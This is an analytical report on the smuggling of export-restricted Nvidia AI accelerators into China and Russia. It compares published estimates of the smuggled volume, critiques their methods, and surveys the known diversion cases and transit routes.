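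Nvidia had insisted for years that there was no black market for its products. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded to the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and had found no proof against Megaspeed. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing him of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia had been unable to open some boxes, which would be hard to reconcile with a complete count. Huang was due to testify to the House Intelligence Committee in a classified session the following week, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due before the Senate committee on 17 December.

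### What a seller can learn from an inspection

Even an inspector who switches on a server can confirm only that it was in the building that day, not who uses it or whether it will stay. A visit also cannot show where the machines the inspector did not see have gone. Nvidia's statement that its visits found no evidence of smuggling is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

A seller could do much better without opening every box. Suppose 50,000 of 136,000 GPUs, or 37%, have gone. If the seller picks ten machines at random from its delivery records and asks to see those ten, the chance that the buyer can produce them all is

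0.63¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

If the buyer chooses which ten machines to show, it can always produce them. The method requires a list of serial numbers, which Nvidia may have to collect from several server makers. The buyer could claim that any missing machines were in transit, but it would then have to produce them within a few days.

If a buyer refuses an inspection, a seller can only threaten to stop selling to it. After Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, Megaspeed had less reason to let Nvidia's inspectors in. Government investigators have stronger powers, but the American departments announced no findings from their visit that month.

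Nvidia has since reorganised its checks. It has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), a report of Huang's statement in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The head of security will report directly to Huang, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. Of these, only the board committee clearly has authority over Huang.

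Nvidia has also deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. If it relies on data sent by the chips, it can't account for machines still in boxes.

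## How many chips have been smuggled into China?

Smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand restricted chips into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate in the most detailed study, by Epoch AI, is the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips, but the true figure could easily be half or double that. Nobody can count the chips directly, because smugglers hide them and American investigators can't search Chinese data centres. Researchers therefore start with the known cases and estimate how many others there are.

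### How the estimates grew

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one of the earliest estimates in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (October 2023). It guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly a few thousand. Chinese companies had little need for more, because they could legally buy the A800 and H800 until that autumn. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen likewise said he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. But industry sources told him that large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024.

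Grunewald and Fist, who wrote the CNAS paper, later published a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). In 2023 they had simulated what a concerted smuggling effort could achieve in 2024 and found a 50% chance of more than 12,500 chips. Their later median was about 11 times as high, so models of this kind can be wrong by a factor of ten.

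| Published | Source | Period | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | CNAS | 2023 | Hundreds of chips, perhaps low thousands | None given |
| June 2025 | Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 17,000 to 770,000 |
| Spring 2026 | ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1.345 million |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

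The ChinaTalk figure comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The article covers all of 2025 and discusses the Supermicro charges, which prosecutors unsealed on 19 March 2026, so it must have appeared between then and Epoch AI's report of 29 April 2026. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, probably a slip for April 2026.

The rows use different units, which exaggerates the growth. Epoch AI estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025, an increase of about two-thirds. Their total computing capacity tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e, because about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

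### The known cases

Epoch AI uses two methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. One starts from chips that left the legal supply chain, and the other from chips on sale in China. For the first, it compiled a list of alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
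| Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| The dealer "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| The dealer "William" | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| The dealer Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 |
| A merchant in Shenzhen | 60 | 19 |
| A college student | 6 | 2 |
| Total, as Epoch AI gives it | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

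Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89% of the total. Both entries use a conversion of roughly 2.5 H100e per B200 instead of the 2.3 used earlier. This adds about 20,000 H100e, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Few of these numbers are counts of actual chips. The entries for Aperia and Li Ming equal $250 million and $140 million divided by $25,000 per chip. The two sums add up to the $390 million in the fraud case that Singapore brought in early 2025, so both entries probably come from that case. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Hao Global is the only case for which Epoch AI takes the number of chips that reached China from a plea agreement, and it accounts for less than 1% of the total.

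### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation to correct the list for false or exaggerated reports, chips that never reached China and undetected cases. The simulation repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of the results.

The correction for undetected cases is by far the largest. Epoch AI's median assumption is that a quarter of the diverted computing capacity has come to light. If the whole list were accurate, the total would be

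282,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.13 million H100e,

which is more than twice Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this method. The difference arises because Epoch AI doesn't accept the whole list before dividing. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers went to China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. It also reduces the whole list for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80%. A calculation using the midpoints of these ranges gets much closer to 530,000.

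| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 × 0.75 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 × 0.5 | 55,000 |
| All other cases | | 30,000 |
| Chips that reached China, if the reports are accurate | | 191,000 |
| Less inaccurate reporting | 191,000 × 0.8 | 153,000 |
| Plus undetected smuggling | 153,000 ÷ 0.25 | about 610,000 |

Epoch AI also discounts the smaller cases individually, which would lower the result further. The median of a simulation can differ from a result calculated with midpoints.

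Epoch AI gives the detection rate as 10 to 80% in the main text, with a median of 25%, but as 10 to 60% in a footnote, with a median of 24.5%. Dividing the 153,000 H100e in the table by these rates gives a total of 1.5 million at 10%, 255,000 at 60% and 191,000 at 80%. The discrepancy therefore affects only the low end of the estimate. Epoch AI's range for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone could produce nearly all of that range.

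### How much smuggling goes undetected?

Epoch AI inferred the 25% by analogy from estimates that the authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It thinks these are better comparisons than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier transactions. The Supermicro indictment, for example, covered purchases from 2024 and 2025. But the analogy is loose, since a tax authority can demand a taxpayer's records and American investigators can't demand those of a data centre in Shenzhen.

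A single detection rate also ignores the difference between large and small schemes. A company that buys $2.5 billion worth of servers faces auditors, inspectors and a suspicious compliance department, while someone who resells a few dozen chips a month may never attract attention. Suppose, to take invented rates, that investigators and reporters find 80% of the computing capacity diverted in very large schemes and 10% of the rest. After the same discounts as before, Supermicro and Megaspeed would account for about 160,000 H100e and the smaller cases for 240,000. The total would be 400,000, compared with 610,000 at a uniform rate of 25%. The uniform rate may therefore give too much weight to the two largest cases.

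Estimates also depend on which sources people search. C4ADS found $13.4 million worth of shipments in trade records, less than half a percent of the value of Epoch AI's list. One Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million of that in a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Because so much of the C4ADS total comes from one company on one day, it is weak evidence of the size of the whole trade.

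Two independent searches could give a firmer estimate of the share of schemes that are found, but reporters and prosecutors don't search independently, because prosecutors read the newspapers and reporters read indictments. If they did search independently, and reporters had found 40 schemes and prosecutors 20, with 5 found by both, then reporters would seem to find about a quarter of all schemes, and the total would be about 160.

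Some cases also take years to become public. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that the Earthmade case, made public in October 2026, concerns shipments from 2023 and 2024. Two Malaysian companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. The $300 million worth of servers in the charges would contain roughly 6,000 to 12,000 H100s, depending on whether they were valued at the manufacturer's price or the resale price in China. That would make the case one of the larger ones on Epoch AI's list but add only 2 to 4% to the total.

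A much larger allegation appeared in November 2026. Grunewald cites a report by the technology publication The Information that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in chip shipments through Chinese companies. These companies allegedly moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than the total on Epoch AI's list. The claim comes from two unnamed people who know Huang, and it's unclear how many of the chips were also Megaspeed's. If it's true, Epoch AI was right to assume that its list missed most of the trade.

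### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI's other method multiplies the number of people selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each one sells. It follows Grunewald and Fist's model for 2024, which uses journalists' surveys of the market.

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips and contacted 25 of them. Many said they got a few dozen chips a month. The following month the New York Times found a similar market of nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. Talking to a seller doesn't prove the seller has any chips, and one dealer can run several stores. Other dealers don't advertise at all. Grunewald and Fist therefore assumed that the true number of sellers could be from about half to about double the 70 or so the Journal found, and used a range of 38 to 150.

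They also searched three Chinese websites themselves and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on one of the sites, the forum Baidu Tieba, stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. If every listing had that much stock behind it, the total would be

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips,

which is the source of their statement that the listings imply about 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and likely unreliable, and use them mainly as evidence that a market exists. Some listings may be fake, while dealers probably negotiate the largest sales in private.

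Sales per seller are much harder to estimate than the number of sellers. Grunewald and Fist assumed an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The middle of so wide a range is best taken as a ratio, meaning the number that is as many times the bottom as the top is times it. That gives about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips each:

75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips a year.

Their own tally of press reports suggested an average of only about 200 chips per seller, which would give 15,000 a year. Most of the estimate therefore depends on sellers who handle far more than that. There is some evidence that they exist. Reporters have described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Allen says The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks in 2024, each of which showed evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At about $50,000 per chip, those eight networks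 alone would have sold 16,000 chips, so 15,000 for the whole market looks too low.

Grunewald and Fist also modelled smuggling through real cloud companies that buy chips in bulk and send some on to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99% of them. But they gave only a 20% chance that smugglers were using this method on a large scale in 2024, alongside the small sellers. The allegations against Megaspeed closely resemble this method.

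For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to 20–200 sellers because reporters had published fewer counts. It also allowed for much larger dealers from April to July, when Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the H20.

The evidence for these larger dealers comes from a July 2025 Financial Times investigation, reposted online as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. It found that dealers had sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips in three months, including Gate of the Era's sales. Sellers advertised openly on the social media platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu, and one distributor compared the trade to a seafood market with no shortage of stock. The B200 was both the most sought-after chip and the most widely available. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

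At that pace, dealers would sell 176,000 H100e in a year, a little over a third of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The $1 billion is a minimum, since reporters can't have found every sale. But the H20 ban may have raised demand for smuggled chips during those three months, so projecting them over the whole year could overstate the total.

The width of the range depends on how much sellers' volumes are assumed to vary together. Treating sellers as independent makes the range too narrow because their good and bad years mostly cancel out, while giving them all the same average makes it implausibly wide because nothing cancels out. Epoch AI chose a middle option that combines a shock to the whole market with variation between individual sellers.

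Finally, Epoch AI adds chips that Chinese companies import themselves, without a dealer that reporters could find. It assumes that 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers, with a range of 57% to 96%. This brings its median estimate to about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Why the combined median is so high

Epoch AI combines the two methods into one estimate and gives more weight to the supply-chain method, because indictments provide specific quantities. That method's estimate is 530,000 and the other's is 700,000, so the weighted average should be below their midpoint of 615,000, but Epoch AI's combined median is 660,000.

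The reason is that Epoch AI averages the random draws, not the medians. In both methods the very high results are much further from the middle than the very low ones. Suppose each method gave 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million with equal probability. The median of each would be 500,000. Drawing one number from each and averaging them gives nine equally likely results:

300,000; 400,000; 400,000; 500,000; **650,000**; 650,000; 750,000; 750,000; 1 million.

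The median rises to 650,000 because a single high draw pulls up the average even if the other is low. Extreme results also become rarer. The chance of 300,000, for example, falls from one in three to one in nine because both draws now have to be low.

Epoch AI's range is justified only if its two estimation methods are largely independent. If both estimates follow a lognormal distribution (the usual skewed shape for such estimates), their errors are unrelated, and the supply-chain method gets 60% of the weight, the combined median is about 660,000, with a range of roughly 290,000 to 1.5 million. This is almost exactly what Epoch AI reports. If the errors always ran in the same direction, the median would be about 600,000 and the range would widen to between 200,000 and 1.9 million.

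### How independent are the estimates?

The two methods use different evidence for the largest quantities. The Supermicro indictment and Megaspeed's import records are largely unrelated to the number of shops a reporter found in 2024. But five of the twelve known cases, including Zhou, William and Mike, also appear in Epoch AI's evidence on sales within China. Grunewald and Fist describe how William helped a Chinese company set up a front company in Malaysia and rented space in a data centre to hold the chips in case Nvidia inspected them. After some weeks the chips went to China. His order of 2,400 chips is therefore evidence of both a diversion in Malaysia and a sale in China.

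Some of the $1 billion worth of chips in the Financial Times report could likewise have been among those Supermicro's customer allegedly diverted that spring. Epoch AI says it can't tell how many. Any overlap doesn't directly inflate Epoch AI's estimate, because it averages the results of the two methods instead of adding them. Adding the 44,000 H100e to the 282,000 could count many chips twice.

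The three studies overlap even more. ChinaTalk took its figure for 2024 from Grunewald and Fist, treated all 140,000 chips as H100s or H200s, and added a simulated 312,000 H100e for 2025. Epoch AI also took its range for the number of sellers in 2024, and most of its range for sales per seller, from Grunewald and Fist. All three studies rely on the same few newspaper investigations and would be too high if those reporters exaggerated the market, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

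Wide ranges also make the estimates more likely to agree. Epoch AI's assumed detection rate varies by a factor of eight, and Grunewald and Fist's assumed sales per seller vary by a factor of almost sixty, so the estimates would probably overlap whether the true total was 300,000 or 1.5 million.

ChinaTalk's range is also probably too wide for the assumptions behind it. ChinaTalk added the lower limits for 2024 and 2025 to get the overall lower limit, and did the same with the upper limits. This would be correct only if the errors in the two years always ran in the same direction.

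A single case can change an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 H100e, to account for the Supermicro charges. Megaspeed has about as large an effect on Epoch AI's estimate. In the midpoint calculation above, the total falls from 610,000 to about 435,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, and rises to about 790,000 if they all did. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, according to Grunewald, but it hasn't said how many it found there.

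Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000 H100e, which seems somewhat overconfident. If its supply-chain estimate has the skewed shape assumed earlier, that estimate alone implies about a 20% chance of a lower total. Only the combined estimate reduces the chance to about 6%. A total in the low hundreds of thousands would mean that investigators and reporters had already found most of the smuggling, which is unlikely but possible.

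### Much larger and much smaller claims

In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, not counting models made for China, such as the H20. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides this by each chip's rated power to get 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. That would be about 3.4 million or 2.1 million H100 equivalents, both above Epoch AI's upper limit of 1.6 million.

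But SemiAnalysis did not explain what its gigawatt figures include. If they cover whole data centres, which draw about twice as much power as their chips, both totals halve, to about 1.7 million and 1.1 million H100e. The lower total is well within Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis also claims that the US Commerce Department shares its assessment, but Thomas, in *SemiAnalysis Suspects US Intelligence Role in Jensen Huang’s Exit*, notes that it offered no evidence. Its figure shouldn't carry as much weight as an estimate whose assumptions anyone can check.

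In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz writes that Epoch AI estimates about 2 million chips entered China covertly in 2024 and 2025. But Epoch AI's April report put the number at 466,000, with an upper limit of about 1.1 million. The 2 million figure is probably a mistake, unless Epoch AI has since revised its estimate drastically.

Plans for data centres are also poor evidence of how many chips arrived, because a company may never manage to buy the chips it plans to use. Quartz reports that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts, which indicates strong demand.

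Nvidia says smuggling is negligible. After the Israeli security firm Lava detected 32 B300s in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, Nvidia put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Nvidia also said that tens of millions of its GPUs were in service in approved countries. Half a percent of 20 million is 100,000 chips, enough for ten of the 10,000-chip clusters costed earlier. The percentage covers only court cases, so it omits any smuggling that prosecutors haven't found. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled total is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity.

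### No reliable estimate for 2026

All the estimates with a published method stop at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis's figure may include chips that arrived in 2026, but it isn't broken down by year.

Prosecutions for smuggling have continued. In the Taiwanese case over B300s, 130 servers were allegedly exported, and 74 of them reportedly reached China. Those 74 servers would contain about 590 chips if each held eight, which is far too few to indicate the total number smuggled into China.

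Smuggling may have risen or fallen since 2025. Chinese companies have had less reason to smuggle H200s since January 2026, when the United States began considering licences for them, and the arrests have disrupted several large operations. But the B200 and B300 remain banned, and they were already about half of the smuggled chips in 2025. The tripling of smuggled computing capacity between 2024 and 2025 is a poor guide to 2026, because part of that growth came from the H20 ban and the arrival of Blackwell chips.

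## How does smuggling into Russia compare?

Russia seems to receive far fewer AI accelerators than China. The largest documented flow was about 8,000 H100s in 2024, equal to 5% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China that year. Most of Russia's restricted imports are ordinary chips, network equipment, machine tools and similar goods. They are worth billions of dollars a year, and many go into weapons.

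US law restricts different exports to China and Russia, though news reports often treat smuggling into the two countries as one trade. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that manufacturers routinely sell ordinary chips to China, while most chip sales to Russia are either prohibited or need a licence, which the government often denies. A microcontroller worth a few dollars can therefore be legal to export to China but illegal to export to Russia.

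### H100 servers from a drug company in Mumbai

Between April and August 2024, an Indian pharmaceutical company called Shreya Life Sciences exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Edge Malaysia (2024). They were worth $300 million. Bloomberg found specifications for 998 of them, all with H100s. This model holds eight accelerators, so those servers contained

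998 × 8 = 7,984 H100s,

or 8,888 if the other 113 had H100s too.

Shreya was an odd exporter of AI servers. It began in Moscow in 1995 as a distributor of medicines, and it owed most of its debt to Promsvyazbank, the state bank that finances Russia's arms industry. It sold Russia only $22 million of medicines between January 2022 and August 2024. One of the two Russian buyers, Main Chain, had existed since January 2023, and its director had previously run a tourism agency and a tour operator. Bloomberg did not identify the end users.

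Dell's Indian subsidiary ordered the servers from Malaysia, though it's unclear who then sold them to Shreya. India imported 1,407 servers of this model from Malaysia between March and August, and Shreya's exports to Russia equalled 79% of that number. Dell says it stopped selling to Russia in February 2022 and requires its resellers to obey export controls.

Shreya didn't need dummy servers or false labels, because India has not joined the Western sanctions and the exports were legal under Indian law. US law still required a licence to re-export the chips. The average price was about $260,000 per server, or $32,500 per H100, compared with roughly $50,000 in the large Chinese deals. The price may have been lower because nobody had to pay for secrecy, but exporters can also understate prices on customs forms.

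The US imposed sanctions on Shreya and Main Chain two days after Bloomberg's story appeared. But the US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024) values Shreya's shipments of American-branded technology since 2023 at only "tens of millions of dollars".

Other trade data fit Bloomberg's figure better. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study by the KSE Institute in Kyiv, tracks Russia's imports of the goods that Western governments most want to keep from its arms industry. One group of these goods covers various electronics and includes the customs code for Dell's servers. Russia's imports of this group from India rose from $1–10 million a month in 2023 to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. Dell's servers may account for much of the surge.

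The same imports fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall to an American letter in July that threatened Indian banks with sanctions. But if one order for about 1,100 servers caused most of the surge, imports would have fallen once the order was complete, even without the letter.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No documented case since then is as large. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found in customs data that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since February 2022, according to LB.ua's *Росія закупила продукції Nvidia на понад 100 млн євро в обхід санкцій* (2026). More than 300 companies supplied the products, and most did so only once. The average is roughly €330,000 per supplier, about the price of one eight-chip server, though the total probably includes many weaker products. Finnish prosecutors have charged the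 head of one supplier, Luminor, with breaking sanctions, which he denies.

Yle's total for nearly five years is much smaller than Bloomberg's for five months. Yle probably counted only goods that the customs papers identified as Nvidia products, and a Dell server containing Nvidia chips would normally appear as a Dell product. If so, Yle's €100 million leaves out the largest known purchase.

Some Chinese dealers also offer smuggled accelerators to Russian customers. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* describes advertisements that the research firm WireScreen found on the Russian-language Telegram channel of Runli, a company in southern China. In October 2026 Runli offered 80 servers with eight B300s each. It said the servers were in Malaysia and could be shipped to Russia through Hong Kong. They would provide about 1,500 H100e of computing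 power and cost around $80 million at Chinese black-market prices. WireScreen could not confirm that Runli had ever shipped restricted Nvidia chips to Russia.

Two Russian manufacturers have announced servers for the H200. YADRO tested one with up to four of the chips, according to www1.ru (2026), and Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a machine by Delta Computers that can hold 20. YADRO must have obtained at least a few H200s, but a product announcement doesn't show how many customers can get them.

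### How many accelerators has Russia obtained?

No one seems to have published an estimate for Russia comparable to Epoch AI's for China. The known cases allow only a rough range.

| Basis | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Shreya, if the Treasury's valuation is right | Less than $100 million ÷ $260,000 × 8 | Less than 3,100 |
| Shreya, servers with confirmed H100s | 998 × 8 | 7,984 |
| All of Shreya's servers plus a separate 9,000 H100s at Sber | 8,888 + 9,000 | About 18,000 |
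| Shreya's confirmed H100s, if they are a quarter of all smuggling | 7,984 ÷ 0.25 | About 32,000 |

The Sber figure comes from RFE/RL (2025), which cites a person with inside knowledge of Sber, the Russian bank that develops the GigaChat model. The person said Sber had accumulated around 9,000 GPUs since February 2022, but RFE/RL could not verify this. If all of them were A100s, they would equal only about 2,900 H100e. Some or all may also have come from Shreya, so adding the two figures may count the same chips twice.

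The last row uses the detection rate that Epoch AI assumes for China, though there is no strong reason to think it applies to Russia. Shreya's exports were easy to find because it declared them openly, which suggests a higher rate. But complete records of Russian customs transactions have been harder to obtain since 2023.

Even 32,000 H100e would be only a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of 159,000 for China in 2024. The share is much smaller if only known cases are counted, since Shreya's confirmed H100s equal about 3% of the total on Epoch AI's list for China. China's economy is eight or nine times as large as Russia's, so Russia's share would be 11 or 12% if smuggling were proportional to the size of the economy.

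Russia has wanted many more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes an earlier plan for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s, which is more than all of Shreya's servers contained.

A Wall Street Journal analysis of United Nations trade data found that Russia's annual imports of GPUs and other chips for AI had fallen 84% from before the war, according to To Vima's *Putin wanted AI supremacy*. The figure is imprecise because customs codes don't isolate AI chips, and an analysis of loose chips would miss complete servers like Shreya's.

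### Russia's trade in ordinary chips

The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan jointly maintain the Common High Priority List, which covers the 50 types of goods that matter most to Russia's arms industry. Its top tier consists of integrated circuits, the ordinary chips that guide missiles and control drones. The other tiers include network equipment, electronic components, bearings and machine tools. Import totals for the whole list are therefore much larger than Russia's chip imports.

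Estimates of those totals disagree sharply. The KSE Institute (2024) found that Russia imported $8.77 billion of priority goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. The FREE Network, a group of economic research institutes, puts the total for the whole year at $12.5 billion, 2% below the pre-war level. These two figures must be based on different lists or methods, because otherwise Russia would have imported $3.7 billion in November and December, more than twice its earlier monthly rate. In its 2026 studies, the KSE Institute instead found that imports fell by more than half for an extended period.

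Some of this disagreement comes from missing records. The 2026 studies rely on other countries' reported exports to Russia. The United Arab Emirates publishes no such figures, and Risinger and colleagues found that reported exports fall well short of the transactions in Russian customs records. Russia's imports may have fallen since the invasion, but probably by less than the 2026 studies suggest.

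The change of suppliers is clearer. China supplied 25 to 30% of Russia's priority goods before the war and now supplies about 75%, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), the July edition of the KSE study. Direct exports from the countries that imposed sanctions have almost disappeared.

Chips have followed a different route from most other priority goods. Russia used to buy them mainly from the Netherlands, spending about $20 million a month in 2021. Those purchases jumped to $63 million in December 2021, two months before the invasion, which suggests stockpiling. Hong Kong has since become the largest source, but its reported sales barely match the earlier Dutch sales. Many of these chips are probably Western products re-exported by Hong Kong traders. If the records are even roughly complete, Russia's chip imports are worth hundreds of millions of dollars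 a year, not billions.

The accelerators smuggled into China may be comparable in value to Russia's whole trade in priority goods. At $25,000 to $37,500 each, the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's figure for two years would have cost about $6–9 billion a year. The KSE Institute counted $8.77 billion of this trade for Russia in ten months.

In 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more for priority goods than China's other customers did. But the premium was smallest for chips and communications equipment, and Russia's average premium across all its suppliers was below 50% for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such results depend heavily on the method. Russian buyers may also have chosen better versions of the same goods.

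The controls have not kept these parts out of Russian weapons. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency has identified 2,797 foreign components in those weapons, 72% of them American, according to Gerut. Some could date from before the invasion, so the count can't measure current smuggling. But the Treasury traced radio transceivers found in Orlan-10 drones to a Hong Kong company that exported them in 2023.

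### Why Russia buys so few accelerators

Russia has no company like Alibaba or ByteDance with enough customers and money to fill one large cluster after another. The war, sanctions and the emigration of specialists have damaged its technology companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Shares in VK, which runs Russia's main social network, have lost more than 80% of their value in five years. Arkady Volozh, who founded the search company Yandex, now runs his AI business from the Netherlands. The business might have bought large clusters for Russia, but it buys them for other countries instead and has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply computing power to Microsoft.

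The clusters would also be expensive for the Russian market. The 10,000 B200s in the earlier estimate would cost $375 million. The entire Russian market for AI software was worth $318 million in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. Russian use of cloud GPUs rose about sixfold in the year to the first half of 2026, but the most widely used GPU was Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card much weaker than an H100.

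Russian companies can also adapt existing AI models, which takes far fewer chips than training new ones from scratch. T-Bank and the telephone company MTS built models on Alibaba's freely available Qwen models, according to tests described in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*.

Russia still has too few GPUs even for its current needs, according to an AI specialist quoted by To Vima, who says the main problem is buying them at scale. Export controls may therefore have weakened Russia's AI companies, leaving them less money to buy smuggled chips. Chinese companies faced controls too, but they could pay for shipments large enough to attract professional smugglers. Russian buyers often have to deal with those same smugglers, who can sell the chips in China without the extra journey or the added risk of sanctions.

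The war creates a different kind of demand because a missile's chips are destroyed when it hits its target, so arms factories need new chips for every missile they build. An AI accelerator can work for years, and a few servers are enough to run trained models for many military tasks. The Jamestown Foundation argues that Russia depends on smuggled hardware for military AI, but that dependence need not involve thousands of chips.

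### Small parcels and heavy servers

Ordinary chips can travel in parcels worth less than a laptop. Chipgoo Electronics, a Hong Kong company that the Treasury sanctioned in October 2024, sent one Russian importer more than 6,000 shipments in ten months of 2023, worth just over $3.6 million in total, or about $600 each. Another Hong Kong company sent 4,300 shipments worth about $930 each. By contrast, a server like Shreya's costs $260,000 and weighs about 100 kilograms.

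| | Chipgoo | Shreya |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Chips and capacitors | AI servers |
| Average value | $600 per shipment | $260,000 per server |
| Number needed to move $300 million worth | 500,000 | About 1,150 |

A smuggler loses more money when customs stops one of these servers than when it stops 400 of Chipgoo's parcels. The server's manufacturer can also afford to visit the buyer and check the serial number, but a distributor can't visit every customer who orders $600 worth of components, many of whom make cars or washing machines. The capacity test described earlier doesn't work for microcontrollers either, because they don't need a data centre.

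Even so, investigators know a lot about the parcels. Many exporters declared the goods and the Russian recipient, so the Treasury could count thousands of shipments. Ukrainian experts can also gather evidence by taking apart crashed drones and missiles.

Stopping the parcels is harder than finding them because traders can easily replace blacklisted companies. A network around Sinno Electronics, a supplier to Russian arms companies, had several firms in Hong Kong. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put one of them, Allparts Trading, on the Entity List in April 2023, a week after someone registered a related firm, Align Trading. Together the two sent more than $27 million worth of chips to Russia. BIS's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) therefore added four addresses in China as well as companies, so that any firm at those addresses, including a new one,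 needs a licence for the goods the rule covers. Traders can still avoid this restriction by moving to another address.

New shell companies are less useful for buying AI servers in bulk, because manufacturers have more reason to check such large orders.

### The transit countries

The two trades share several transit countries.

| Place | Trade to Russia | Trade to China |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Supplies about 75% of priority goods | Destination |
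| Hong Kong | Largest source of restricted chips | Last stop in several cases |
| Turkey | Major route for European goods | No case described above |
| United Arab Emirates | About 5% of priority goods in 2023 | BIS has required licences since 2023 for fear of diversion |
| Central Asia | Companies that pose as buyers of machine tools | No case described above |
| India | AI servers and other electronics in 2024 | Small shipments found by C4ADS |
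| Malaysia | Source of Shreya's servers | Frequent stop for AI servers |
| Thailand | One company sent $57 million worth of goods in 2023–24 | Reported base of Company-1 |
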